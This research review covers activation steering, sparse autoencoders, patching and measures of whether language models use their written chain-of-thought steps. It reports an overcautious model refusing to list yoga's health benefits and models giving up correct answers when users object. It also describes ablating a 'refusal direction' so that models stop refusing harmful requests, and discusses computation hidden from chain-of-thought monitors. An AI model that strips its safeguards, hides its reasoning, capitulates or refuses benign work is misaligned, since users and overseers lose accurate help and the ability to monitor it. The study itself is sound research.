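# Steering the Internal Reasoning of Language Models, and What It Shows About How They Reason

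## Written reasoning, internal activations and steering

A language model is a program that continues text. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text, called the chain of thought, reads like a record of how the model reached its answer. For each piece of text, the model also computes long lists of numbers called activations. In steering, researchers change what a model does by adding a chosen list of numbers, called a vector, to these activations without changing the model itself. They first used steering to shift the mood or topic of a text, and more recently to change how a model reasons.

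*Can Aha Moments be Fake?* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a model appearing to check its answer to a geometry problem. The problem asks for the side length of a regular octagon made by cutting the corners off a ten-inch square. The model works out 10√2 − 10, about 4.14 inches, then writes that it will compute this more accurately, repeats the calculation with more decimals and gets 4.14 again. Altering the lines of this check hardly changed the model's confidence in its answer. The paper also looks at cases where the earlier steps contain errors and the check is right, but the model still gives the wrong answer. Adding a vector to the activations of the check, without changing its words, recovered the right answer in about 51% of these cases at best. So something in the activations that readers can't see in the text seems to influence whether a written step affects the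 answer.

### How a transformer produces text

Nearly all of these models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one. That vector is the starting value of the token's residual stream, a vector that every layer reads from and adds to. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe the stream as the sum of the original vector and everything the layers have added so far. What one layer adds stays in the stream for later layers to read unless some layer deletes it, so the stream acts as a kind of memory.

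Each layer makes two additions. If xᵢ is the residual stream of token i as it enters a layer, then

x̃ᵢ = xᵢ + Attn(x₁, …, xᵢ)

xᵢ(next) = x̃ᵢ + MLP(x̃ᵢ)

The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network that processes each token separately, while attention moves information between tokens. For token i, an attention head computes a weight for each token up to and including i, then adds the weighted sum of vectors from their streams to the stream of token i. Heads operate on activations, so they can use information that earlier layers have added. For example, the token "12" enters the model as the same vector wherever it occurs, but after some layers its stream may also contain what is being counted, and heads can pass that information to later tokens.

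After the last layer, the model turns the final token's stream into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It picks one token, appends it to the text and runs again on the longer text. Each run is called a forward pass.

### What a chain of thought adds

Getting models to reason in writing became common after Wei, Wang and colleagues published *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022). They put eight worked examples in the prompt. In one, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3, and the example spells out that the cans hold 6 balls in total and that 5 + 6 = 11. Given such examples, models wrote out their own steps, and the largest GPT and PaLM models more than doubled their scores on GSM8K, a set of math word problems. Having models write a row of dots instead of the steps, or write the reasoning after the answer, did not noticeably improve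 results over answering directly.

The model's architecture suggests why writing would help. Within a forward pass, information moves up through the layers and along to later tokens. A result from the last layer can return to the first layer and start another long calculation only if the model writes a token, which is then fed back in as input. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the chain of thought serves as working memory, and that any sufficiently long series of dependent steps has to pass through it.

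He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, turned this argument into a proof. A pass through a fixed number of layers is a circuit of fixed depth. Longer input makes the circuit wider but not deeper, whereas writing T tokens puts T passes in sequence. Every task therefore has a ceiling, the best accuracy that a circuit of fixed depth can reach on it. If someone replaces a model's chain of thought with material that doesn't depend on the chain's content, the model's accuracy can't exceed that ceiling. One test task amounts to following a sequence of rearrangements of five objects and reporting the combined result. Its ceiling is chance, a random guess among sixty possibilities. Small transformers that wrote down the running result solved the task at every length from 8 to 128, but their accuracy fell to chance when the researchers erased what the models had written.

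Nobody knows how much models depend on their written reasoning in ordinary mathematics. Erasing the chain of thought lowered the accuracy of open reasoning models by 0.52 to 0.82 on MATH-500 and AIME, two sets of competition problems. Shuffling its sentences did not lower accuracy, and when researchers kept only the first part of a chain, accuracy depended on how often that part already stated the answer. Deleting a finished chain can delete the answer along with the reasoning, so the drop does not show which sentences contributed to the answer.

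Korbak and colleagues claim only that some of the reasoning must appear in the chain of thought, so the chain may be incomplete. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) estimates how much computation can happen between one written token and the next. It counts the longest sequence of elementary operations, such as additions, in which each operation depends on the one before. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, the upper bound is 11,662 operations. An addition is much smaller than a step of reasoning, and the true figure may be lower, but the model can clearly do a good deal of computation that it does not write down.

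Experiments with filler, meaning tokens without relevant content, show that models can use some of this room. The dots of 2022 did not improve performance. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) showed that filler can match a chain of thought on certain tasks, though commercial models of the time, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, gained nothing from it on common benchmarks. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt had Claude Opus 4.5 answer fairly easy competition problems with no written reasoning. Adding filler, such as counting numbers, before the answer raised its accuracy from 45% to 51%. This is compatible with the proof about fixed depth, because filler gives the model more positions at which to compute in parallel but doesn't add layers.

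### The tools

Write h for the activation of one token at one layer. Activation addition, the basic form of steering, replaces it with

h′ = h + αv

where v is a direction, a vector taken to stand for some property or behaviour, and α sets the strength. The model then carries on through its remaining layers from h′. Its weights stay the same. The experimenter has to choose the layer, the tokens and α, usually by trying out several values.

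The direction most often comes from a difference in means. Collect activations from a set A of examples that show the behaviour and a set B of examples that do not, and subtract the averages:

v = mean of h over A − mean of h over B

Any other average difference between A and B also ends up in v. If the examples in A are longer, v will partly be a direction for length.

Researchers can also remove a direction. Let r̂ = v/‖v‖ be the same direction scaled to length one. Projecting it out means

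h′ = h − (r̂ · h) r̂

which leaves h with no component along r̂.

Real activations often have thousands of entries, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose A contains (4, 5) and (6, 3), with mean (5, 4), and B contains (1, 1) and (3, −1), with mean (2, 0). The difference between the means is v = (3, 4), which has length 5, so r̂ = (0.6, 0.8). A new activation h = (2, 1) has component 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2 along r̂. Adding v with α = 0.5 gives (3.5, 3) and raises the component to 4.5. Projecting the direction out of h instead gives (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6) and reduces the component to 0. Neither operation changes the part of h at right angles to v, which has length 1.

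Addition shifts every activation by the same amount, including those that had no component along v, whereas projection removes only the component that was already there. Addition may therefore produce a behaviour that the model would never have reached through v on its own.

Sparse autoencoders offer another source of directions, one meant to separate the things that a difference in means lumps together. Such a network rewrites h as a long list z, most of whose entries are zero, and then rebuilds h from the list:

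z = φ(Eh + b),  ĥ = Dz + c

Here φ is a simple function that acts on each entry separately. Training chooses the matrices E and D and the offsets b and c to make ‖h − ĥ‖² + λΩ(z) small on average, where Ω(z) penalizes lists with too much activity and λ sets the weight of that penalty. Each entry of z is a feature, and its direction is the matching column of D. In *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) steer by raising feature k from zₖ to zₖ′, rebuilding the activation with and without the change, and adding only the difference to h, so that the autoencoder's errors cancel. Since the rebuilding step is linear, the difference is (zₖ′ − zₖ)dₖ, where dₖ is the feature's direction. The method is therefore activation addition with a direction taken from the autoencoder.

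Activation patching tests what an activation carries without using a steering direction. The experimenter saves an activation while the model works on one problem, then copies it into the same place while the model works on a second. If the answer shifts towards that of the first problem, the saved activation carried something the answer depends on. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) applied a version of this to filler tokens in two open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. Copying the stored attention data at the filler positions from one example to another swapped the answers, which is good evidence that the models were computing at those positions.

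A linear probe predicts a quantity y from an activation h without changing the activation. The prediction is ŷ = w · h + b, with w and b fitted to examples where y is known. If the probe predicts well, h contains information about y in a simple form, but this does not show that the model uses that information.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* that why adding a vector works is less clear than the formulas make it seem. The usual explanation is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that models encode concepts as directions. They propose that steering shifts the model's prior belief in a concept, while examples in the prompt add evidence for it. Predictions from this account correlated at 0.98 with the behaviour of Llama-3.1-8B on data held out from the fit. However, the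 tests were yes-or-no questions about personality, and a chain of dependent steps may well behave differently.

### From sentiment to reasoning

Chain-of-thought prompting partly inspired work on steering. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) observed that telling a model to think step by step improves its performance without giving it new information about the problem. They took this as a sign that models have abilities that ordinary prompts don't bring out, and tried to elicit them by changing the activations. Earlier, Dathathri and colleagues (2020) had used a separate classifier to adjust activations, and Subramani and colleagues (2022) had searched for steering vectors by gradient descent, which required a new search for each vector. Turner and colleagues instead computed a vector from two prompts. They subtracted the activations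 for "Hate" from those for "Love" and added the result while a model continued the words "I hate you because", and the model produced a declaration of love. A similar vector for weddings, added at the best layer, raised the share of GPT-2-XL's texts that discussed weddings from about 2% to over 90%.

The best-known direction is the one for refusal. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, computed it in 13 open chat models by taking the difference between the mean activations on harmful and harmless instructions. When they projected the direction out at every layer, the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests. Adding it at one layer made the models refuse harmless requests, and one declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous. Later work followed this pattern of both removing and adding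 a direction.

The title's claim of a single direction has held up less well. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found distinct directions for 11 categories of refusal, although steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing and refusing too often. A vector can therefore control a behaviour reliably even if the model also represents that behaviour in other ways.

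Steering vectors for reasoning followed in 2025. Tang and colleagues used steering to get models to produce long chains of thought, and Venhoff and colleagues used it to change the style of reasoning. In *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) averaged activations from just before the model starts to reason, then subtracted the average for easy mathematics questions from the averages for harder ones. Subtracting the resulting vector during steering shortened the reasoning and generally lowered accuracy, while the text after the reasoning stayed the same length. Adding a little of it helped slightly, with average gains on three benchmarks of 0.46 to 2.35 percentage points across five models. In 2026, He, Xiong and colleagues got models to reason step by step under a direct prompt, which asks for the answer alone, by increasing the activation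 of a single feature at the first generated token.

All of these vectors change what the model goes on to write. Zhao and colleagues' vector acts on a step that is already written, so it is a more direct test of how the text relates to the model's computation.

### Two uses of "latent reasoning"

In work on ordinary models, "latent reasoning" means computation in the activations that contributes to an answer, whether or not the model writes it out. The computation that models do over filler tokens is an example. Other researchers use the phrase for models designed to reason in continuous states. *Think in Latent, Explain in Language* (2026) describes such a model as feeding its final hidden state straight back in as the next input instead of choosing a word. Information then returns from the last layer to the first without passing through text. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that this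 drastically increases the length of computation that can go on unseen, unless someone can interpret the states. The models that Zhao, Sheng, He and their colleagues steered are all ordinary ones, which still produce a readable token at the end of every pass.

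## What it takes to show that a direction controls reasoning

A large enough vector will change what a model writes, whatever the vector represents, so a changed answer alone does not show that a direction controls a behaviour. Researchers need several tests because each rules out a different explanation for the change.

A direction is sufficient for a behaviour if adding it makes the behaviour appear where it was absent. It is necessary if removing it stops the behaviour where it would have occurred. A direction can be sufficient without being necessary if the model has another way to produce the behaviour. The effect is specific if random vectors of equal size have neither effect. Subtracting the direction should also have the opposite effect to adding it, whereas a general disturbance would have much the same effect with either sign. These results have to hold on new examples, because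 a direction computed as a difference in means can reflect accidental features of the examples used to compute it. The model also has to keep functioning, because a model that writes nonsense loses most behaviours, whether or not the direction controls them. Causal control is a matter of degree, and removing a direction rarely ends a behaviour completely.

### A case that reports most of the tests

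Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, ran most of these tests on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. The prompts asked for mildly objectionable content, such as a message with an unkind premise. The model asked a clarifying question instead of answering on 42 of 100 prompts. Jalal-Kamali computed the direction from half of the prompts and tested it on the other half, with a panel of language models labelling the responses. The direction was the difference in mean activations between prompts that led to a clarifying question and the rest, measured at the last token of each prompt and layer 40 of 80.

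Without steering, the model asked a clarifying question on 40% of the test prompts. Adding the direction at the highest strength raised this to 86%, and subtracting it at the same strength lowered it to zero. For the removal test, Jalal-Kamali projected the direction out at every layer, because later layers can add it back. Clarifying questions fell from 21 of 50 to 9, and from 23 of 50 to 5 when the two halves of the data were swapped. Removing a random direction instead left 19 and 23 clarifying questions, respectively, although it changed the wording of 42 and 44 of the 50 texts. The directions from the two halves had a cosine similarity of 0.82, where 1 would mean they pointed the same way.

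Removing a random direction is a weak control because it takes away very little, even though the random direction has the same length as the one being tested. This model's activations have 8,192 entries, and a random direction typically captures about a ninetieth of an activation's length. The wording still changed, but a small change to the activations could cause that, because the model always picked its likeliest token and one different token can alter everything after it. A stricter control is a direction computed in the same way from two groups that do not differ in the behaviour. Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, included one, fitted to two sets of harmless prompts.

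Jalal-Kamali does not report a comparison with a random vector for the addition test, in which the largest added vector was about as long as the activation. The effect reversed with the vector's sign, which partly makes up for this, since damage alone would be unlikely to raise the rate with one sign and lower it with the other. The texts stayed fluent and on task at both extremes, but the study does not report how the model did on unrelated tasks.

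### Steering as a shift in odds

Rates like these, measured at several strengths, can also test an account of what steering does. Let p be the probability of a behaviour, so that p/(1 − p) is its odds. Bigelow and colleagues assume that a model's belief in a concept depends on the activation h as in a logistic classifier:

log(p / (1 − p)) = w · h + b

Replacing h with h + αv gives

log(p / (1 − p)) = w · h + b + α(w · v)

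The new term doesn't depend on the input, so each unit of strength multiplies the odds by the same factor. If that factor is 9, one unit raises a probability of 10% to 50%, a second raises it to 90% and a third to about 99%. The probability follows an S-shaped curve as strength increases, and the curve is steepest around 50%. One unit raises a probability of 0.1% to only 0.9%, so the same direction can seem to have little effect on a rare behaviour and a large effect on one the model was already close to showing.

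Examples in the prompt add their own term to the same sum, so steering and examples can partly replace each other. Bigelow and colleagues used this to predict how many examples Llama-3.1-8B would need, at each steering strength, to become more likely than not to adopt a persona. The predictions correlated at 0.97 with the observed numbers. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) derives a similar rule for single tokens in a simplified model. In that model, steering multiplies the probability of each token z by exp(αM(z)) and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. M(z) measures how much more likely the token is in examples with the concept than in examples without it.

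Jalal-Kamali's rates rise with every step, as the account predicts, but converting them to log-odds shows a less regular picture:

| Strength | −12 | −6 | −3 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarifying questions | 0% | 4% | 16% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 86% |
| Log-odds | undefined | −3.2 | −1.7 | −0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 1.8 |

Equal steps in strength should add equal amounts to the log-odds. Raising the strength from −6 to 0 adds 2.8, but raising it from 0 to 6 adds only 0.8. These figures are noisy because there are only 50 prompts at each strength, and averaging over prompts that start from different odds also bends the curve. The account may still be roughly right for this behaviour, but these data do not show a constant shift.

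Bigelow and colleagues report that the relation broke down at large steering strengths, and that steering usually worked in only one layer or a few. In some models, such as Phi-4-mini-instruct, steering had no clear effect. Their formula fits averages over many inputs better than it fits individual inputs.

### Averages and individual inputs

A vector that steers a model as intended on average can have the opposite effect on some inputs, so steering does not add a constant amount to the log-odds. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) found that the effect varied widely between inputs and that, for some concepts, spurious biases accounted for a substantial part of it. Several vectors also failed after reasonable changes to the prompt. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues,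 2025) compared seven ways of writing the prompts used to derive a vector. All seven worked on average, and none was clearly better than the rest, but all often had the opposite of the intended effect on individual inputs.

The most likely reason is that some behaviours don't correspond to a single direction. Suppose one pair of examples differs by (1, 1) and another by (1, −1). Their average is (1, 0), which matches neither. Braun (2026) tested this idea in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, using 36 sets of two-choice questions with Llama 2-7B-Chat. Steering was more reliable when the differences between paired examples pointed the same way, and when the vector separated the two groups of activations well.

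*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) seems to contradict this, having found no relation across 50 behaviours between the size of the mean difference and steering success. But separation depends on the spread within each group as well as the distance between their means. Two groups whose means lie 3 apart with a spread of 1 overlap much less than two whose means lie 10 apart with a spread of 10. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) found that simple measures of separation tracked steerability across several model families, even after controlling for major confounders.

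Steering can fail for more than one reason, though. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) sorted the prompts on which steering failed. In the largest group, which made up 30% to 90% of failures depending on the model family, the activation already pointed away from the steering direction before steering. In another 10% to 27%, the model was so sensitive to small disturbances that steering had little systematic effect.

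A study should therefore count the inputs that move the wrong way as well as measure the average change. In Jalal-Kamali's first removal test, 14 prompts stopped producing a clarifying question and 2 started. In the second, 18 stopped and none started. Such one-sided changes are much stronger evidence than the same net change with many inputs moving in each direction.

### Activations that no prompt produces

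Steering can also put a model into a state that it never reaches on its own. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found that three common kinds of intervention, including ones based on a difference in means, all moved activations outside their natural distribution. This is harmless if later layers ignore the part that changed. To show how it can mislead, they built a small network that sorts inputs into classes A and B using the sum of three hidden units. Adding the difference in means to the activations of class B inputs made the network classify them as A, as intended. For one of the two class B inputs, however, that answer came from the third unit alone, which is inactive on every natural input.

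Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove under practical assumptions that almost surely no prompt can exactly reproduce a steered activation. They conclude that steering a model into a behaviour is not evidence that a prompt could produce the same behaviour. The proof covers only exact reproduction, so a steered activation may still be close to activations that prompts produce.

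Researchers can measure how far an intervention moves a model's activations from their original values. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) intervened on Gemma 3 as it stated its confidence in an answer. The changed activations had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the originals and were between 0.91 and 1.10 times as long. Natural activations at the same position varied in length by about as much. The same interventions one token later moved the activations about as far but had a markedly different effect on the stated confidence. This comparison is more convincing than the distances alone because the size of the disturbance is roughly the same at both tokens. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) takes another approach, fitting a curved surface to natural activations and moving along it instead of in a straight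 line.

### The subspace illusion

The silent unit in that small network resembles a problem researchers had already found in activation patching. They can copy just the component of an activation along one direction from one run to another, rather than the whole activation. If the output changes as expected, they may conclude that the direction carries the relevant information. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that this conclusion can be wrong.

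Their simplest example is a network that stores its input x as h = (x, 0, x) and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The first entry doesn't affect the output, the second would but is always zero, and the third determines the output. The stored state is (1, 0, 1) for input 1 and (3, 0, 3) for input 3. Copying the component along (1, 1, 0) from the second state into the first gives (2, 1, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 1 + 1 = 3. The network behaves as if its input were 3, although the third entry still holds 1. The patch used variation in the first entry, which has no effect on the output, to change the second entry, which is normally zero.

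They found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, in sentences where the model has to work out which of two people receives something. Copying the entire activation of one MLP layer was meant to reduce the model's preference for the right name, but increased it by 8%. Copying along a single direction, trained to make the patch succeed, reduced the preference by 46.7%. The reduction shrank to 13.5% when they removed the part of that direction that the layer's output weights map to zero. That part can't affect the layer's output, so removing it should make no difference if the model really uses the direction. For a trained direction in the residual stream, the reduction fell only from 140.7% to 127.5% in the same test, and they argue that directions there are less prone to the illusion.

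Researchers still dispute whether "illusion" is the right word. Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that such effects might reveal latent causal structure. Makelov and colleagues themselves note that rotating the axes in the three-entry network makes the suspect direction the genuine one, though they consider this implausible for real models.

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) made the dispute measurable by comparing the effect of a trained direction with the effect of copying the whole activation. Copying involves no training, so its effect comes from the network alone. To a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest pushes the output the other way. In six small models, trained directions had larger effects than the whole activation at 16,489 of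 18,221 sites, where a site is a part of the input at one layer. Most of the excess came from a training objective that rewards ever larger effects, and training the directions to match the whole activation's effect removed most of it. The effects of differences in means, which involve no such training, added up to 0.88 times the whole effect, excluding one task where the comparison does not apply.

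This is partly reassuring for most reasoning vectors, which are differences in means in the residual stream. However, Tanyel and Ayvaz tested copying, where the second run fixes the size of the change, whereas in steering the experimenter can choose any strength. Their comparison can also miss some cases, such as the three-entry network, where the suspect direction has exactly the same effect as the whole activation.

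### Choosing layers and strengths

*When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) covers 150 concepts and 50 prompts in three small models, and found that the useful range of steering strengths varied substantially between concepts. For some concepts, a small increase in strength took the model from too little steering to too much. Some prompts produced the target concept without steering, so a success rate means little unless it is compared with the rate at strength zero.

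When researchers search many layers and strengths for a setting that works, the best one will look good partly by luck. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale*, show how large this effect can be. They looked for a direction behind a model's tendency to give up a correct answer when the user objects, and registered their hypotheses and thresholds before collecting data. They scored each direction by how often it ranked a case where the model gave in above one where it held firm, so guessing would score 0.5. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the best of 336 attention heads scored 0.677. They then shuffled the labels, repeated the whole search many times and recorded the best score each time. About 5% of the shuffled searches reached 0.678 or more, so the best head did not pass their test.

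Aamir and Bin Adil also removed directions from the residual stream and tested the result on held-out questions. In Qwen2.5-7B, where the direction scored 0.778, the rate of giving in fell from 17.8% to 13.0%, a drop of 4.8 points with a 95% interval from 1.2 to 8.3. Removal had no detectable effect in Llama-3.1-8B, where the direction scored 0.710, or in Qwen2.5-1.5B, where it scored 0.632 but was still statistically significant. They conclude that the strength of a direction predicts its causal role and that statistical significance does not. Three models are limited evidence for such a rule, and the interval for Qwen2.5-1.5B runs from a drop of 5.9 points to a rise of 2.1, which does not rule out an effect as large as the one in the 7B model.

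Effects of a few points are also easy to produce by accident. Running a model at lower numerical precision changed about one label in ten. In Llama-3.1-8B, the software for intervening on activations caused repetitive loops in 13% of responses even when no intervention was applied, compared with under 1% in ordinary use. Baseline and steered runs therefore need to use the same software and precision.

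How much a direction appears to control also depends on which outcome researchers measure. Foo and Lee found that removing a refusal direction shifted the odds that the first word would signal a refusal by similar amounts in four audio models, but the share of refusals that turned into harmful answers ranged from 0% to 75%.

### A checklist for reasoning directions

The case that a direction controls some part of a model's reasoning is strong to the extent that:

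- adding the direction raises the behaviour above its rate at strength zero, and subtracting it has the opposite effect;
- removing the direction lowers the natural rate;
- random vectors of equal size do neither, and removal also has a control direction that carries comparable variation;
- the researchers fixed the layer, tokens and strength before looking at the test examples, or corrected for the search;
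- few individual inputs move the wrong way;
- the changed activations stay near the natural range, or equal changes elsewhere have no such effect;
- for a trained direction, copying the whole activation at the same place also has an effect;
- the outcome is what the model writes or answers, and the model still performs normally on other tasks.

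## When a model counts as using a step it has written

To test whether a direction makes a model use a step, researchers need a way to tell whether the model used it. Zhao and colleagues define a model as using a step to the extent that altering the step changes the model's confidence in its answer. They call their measure the True-Thinking Score.

### How the score works

Each sentence of the chain of thought counts as a step. To test a step, Zhao and colleagues cut the chain off right after it and append the words "The final result is", so that the model has to answer at once. They then record the probability the model assigns to y*, its answer after the full chain. This answer may be wrong, since the aim is to find out what influenced the model's answer.

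They then shift the numbers in the step up or down by a random 1, 2 or 3, which hardly changes its wording or length. To test whether the step is necessary, they leave the earlier steps intact and compare the model's confidence with the original and the altered step. To test whether the step is sufficient, they repeat the comparison after altering the numbers in all the earlier steps too. A sufficient step can move the model towards its answer when the rest of the text no longer supports that answer.

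If C stands for the earlier steps, s for the tested step, and C′ and s′ for the altered versions, the score is

TTS(s) = ½ ( |P(y* | C, s) − P(y* | C, s′)| + |P(y* | C′, s) − P(y* | C′, s′)| )

The question stays intact throughout. Because the formula uses absolute values, a step that pushes the model away from its answer also counts as used.

In an invented example, a model works out an area, and step s then reaches the same area by another method. With the earlier steps intact, the model's confidence is 0.95 with s and 0.94 with the altered s. With the earlier steps altered, it is 0.40 with s and 0.10 with the altered s. The score is the average of the two differences, (0.01 + 0.30)/2 = 0.155. A necessity test alone would measure only the effect of 0.01, which would suggest that the model did not use the second method, although it did once the first became unreliable.

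Averaging the two effects makes high scores hard to reach. Suppose an answer depends completely on a step, but only in combination with the steps before it. Altering the step has an effect of 1 when the earlier steps are intact and 0 when they are not, so the step scores 0.5. To score above 0.7, a step needs an effect above 0.4 in both comparisons. The share of steps above 0.7 therefore leaves out some steps that are necessary for the answer.

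### Most steps score close to zero

On AIME problems, the steps written by a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on reasoning text from DeepSeek-R1 had a mean score of about 0.03. Only 6.4% of the steps scored above 0.3, and 2.3% scored above 0.7. High-scoring and low-scoring steps were mixed along the chain.

Zhao and colleagues then tested models with up to a trillion parameters. On MATH, roughly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.005 or less, low enough to count as decorative. The share was lower for the larger models. The low-scoring steps included calculations as well as checks and restatements. In one chain, after a model had found that 20% of 50% of 80 is 8, it began a check by multiplying 0.2 by 0.5, and this check scored below 0.005.

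Thinking Machines' *True-Thinking Score (TTS)*, a replication by an AI company, covers 50 MATH problems for each of three other models:

| | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.6-27B | DeepSeek-V3.1 (671B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps per problem | 31.7 | 27.1 | 11.3 |
| Mean score | 0.054 | 0.086 | 0.144 |
| Steps at 0.7 or above | 2.0% | 3.0% | 5.0% |
| Steps at 0.005 or below | 59.3% | 55.1% | 35.1% |
| Problems answered correctly | 58% | 60% | 70% |

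Multiplying the shares by the number of steps shows that each model wrote fewer than one step scoring 0.7 or above per problem, with hardly any difference between models. The number of decorative steps fell from about 19 per problem in the smallest model to 4 in the largest. DeepSeek-V3.1 had a lower decorative share mainly because it wrote less.

The replication also differs from the original in a way that probably inflates the decorative shares. Thinking Machines measured confidence in the correct answer, not in the answer the model gave. When a model is going to answer wrongly, its confidence in the correct answer can stay near zero throughout, so every step scores near zero whether the model used it or not. Scores were near zero on the problems that the models got wrong, which made up 30% to 42% of the total.

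The share of steps found to be decorative also depends on how researchers divide the text. Thinking Machines found that 36% to 57% of self-checking steps were decorative, compared with 12% to 21% in the original work. It split the text at words such as "Wait" and "So", which can separate "Wait, let me re-check" from the recalculation that follows and leave a step that contributes little to any answer.

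Zhao and colleagues also used the scores to prune chains of thought, then trained models on their own shortened reasoning. The models performed about as well as before. Zhao and colleagues report that this cut length by 66%, but their table shows a drop from 732 tokens to 488, which is a cut of one third. The 66% may describe what was left, since 488 is about 67% of 732. Successful pruning shows that a model can learn to manage without the deleted steps, but it may have relied on them before the training. Zhao and colleagues make the same objection to earlier work on compressing chains of thought.

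### Steps that are hard to classify

Suppose a chain of thought gives a circle's radius as 65/8 and restates it three sentences later. Altering the restatement may change little if the earlier steps are intact. But when the earlier steps are altered, an intact restatement is the only place the right value appears, so a model that reads it will become more confident. The restatement can then get a substantial score without adding any reasoning. A high score shows that the model uses the text of a step, which is less than the name "true thinking" suggests.

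When two steps back each other up, the score credits both. The model has to answer right after the tested step, so the earlier step is tested before its backup has been written. The later step gets credit when the earlier steps are altered. This works for any number of backups as long as they are numbers in the text, but it fails if the backup is the question itself. A model that can work out 20% of 50% of 80 directly may stay confident in 8 however its written steps are altered, and all of those steps will then score near zero.

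So a decorative step may be either unused or redundant, and we cannot always tell which from the score. Zhao and colleagues conclude that models often write out steps without performing them internally, which goes beyond what they measured. A model has to compute or recall 0.1 before it can write that 0.2 × 0.5 is 0.1, so in that sense it did perform the step. A low score reflects what happened after the model wrote the step. The model may have ignored the sentence, read it and gained no new information from it, or recognized the altered number as a mistake and kept using the correct one. Zhao and colleagues themselves describe the score as an approximate probe that may miss some causal pathways.

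Using probabilities also hides some effects. If altering a step lowers confidence from 0.9999 to 0.999, the odds against the answer rise tenfold, but the probability falls by only 0.0009. One check by Nemotron3-Nano, on a problem whose answer was cot x, changed the model's confidence by 6.4 × 10⁻¹² with the earlier steps intact. A model that is already almost certain has almost no room to become more confident, so this tiny change does not show that the model ignored the check.

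The same problem can make the scores of early steps too low. Suppose a model writes "Let me put the square on a coordinate grid" and solves the whole problem that way. If it has to answer right after this sentence, it has calculated nothing yet, so its confidence in the eventual answer is close to zero with or without the plan. The plan therefore scores near zero, even though it shaped all the later text. Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit*, object that measures of progress based on partial chains undervalue such preparatory steps. Thinking Machines found that the last steps before the answer had the highest scores, and inferred that earlier steps explore without making progress. Scores based on early-exit answers could show that pattern even if the early steps had made the solution possible.

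The plan also contains no numbers to alter. Zhao and colleagues delete such steps, which is a much bigger change than an offset of 1 or 2. They also change only numbers when they alter the context, so when the earlier steps are mostly words, the altered context is nearly identical to the original and the sufficiency test adds little. For CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions, they had GPT-5 write subtle distortions instead. In an explanation of where to find magazines, "bookstores" became "train stations". These distortions keep the text coherent, but the score then depends on how strongly GPT-5 distorts each step. Most scores were again low.

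### Letting the model continue

An alternative is to let the model finish its reasoning. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) compared this with early-exit answers on the same 20 chains of thought, which a 14-billion-parameter model wrote for ten difficult mathematics problems. When they made the model answer before and after each sentence, calculations shifted its answers most. They then had it continue 100 times from each point, either keeping the original sentence or replacing it with one that had a different meaning. In this second test, sentences that stated plans or expressed doubt, including decisions to backtrack, had larger effects than calculations.

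A calculation often follows from an earlier plan. If the calculation is removed, the model writes it again, so the final answer changes little. Replacing the plan can change the reasoning that follows. This is why early-exit answers pick out the sentence that supplies the result, whereas resampling picks out the sentence that led the model to produce it.

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, take the second idea further. They define the importance of a step as its advantage, a term from reinforcement learning:

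A = P(original answer | text up to and including the step) − P(original answer | text before the step)

They estimated each probability from 50 continuations. In one geometry problem, a sentence saying that a point's coordinates might be wrong raised the probability from about 52% to 94%, while a similar sentence about the problem setup left it unchanged. In Qwen3-1.7B with its thinking mode off, 1.8% of steps changed the probability by more than 10 percentage points. A similar share of steps, 2.3%, had True-Thinking Scores above 0.7, but neither figure is evidence for the other because they count different things.

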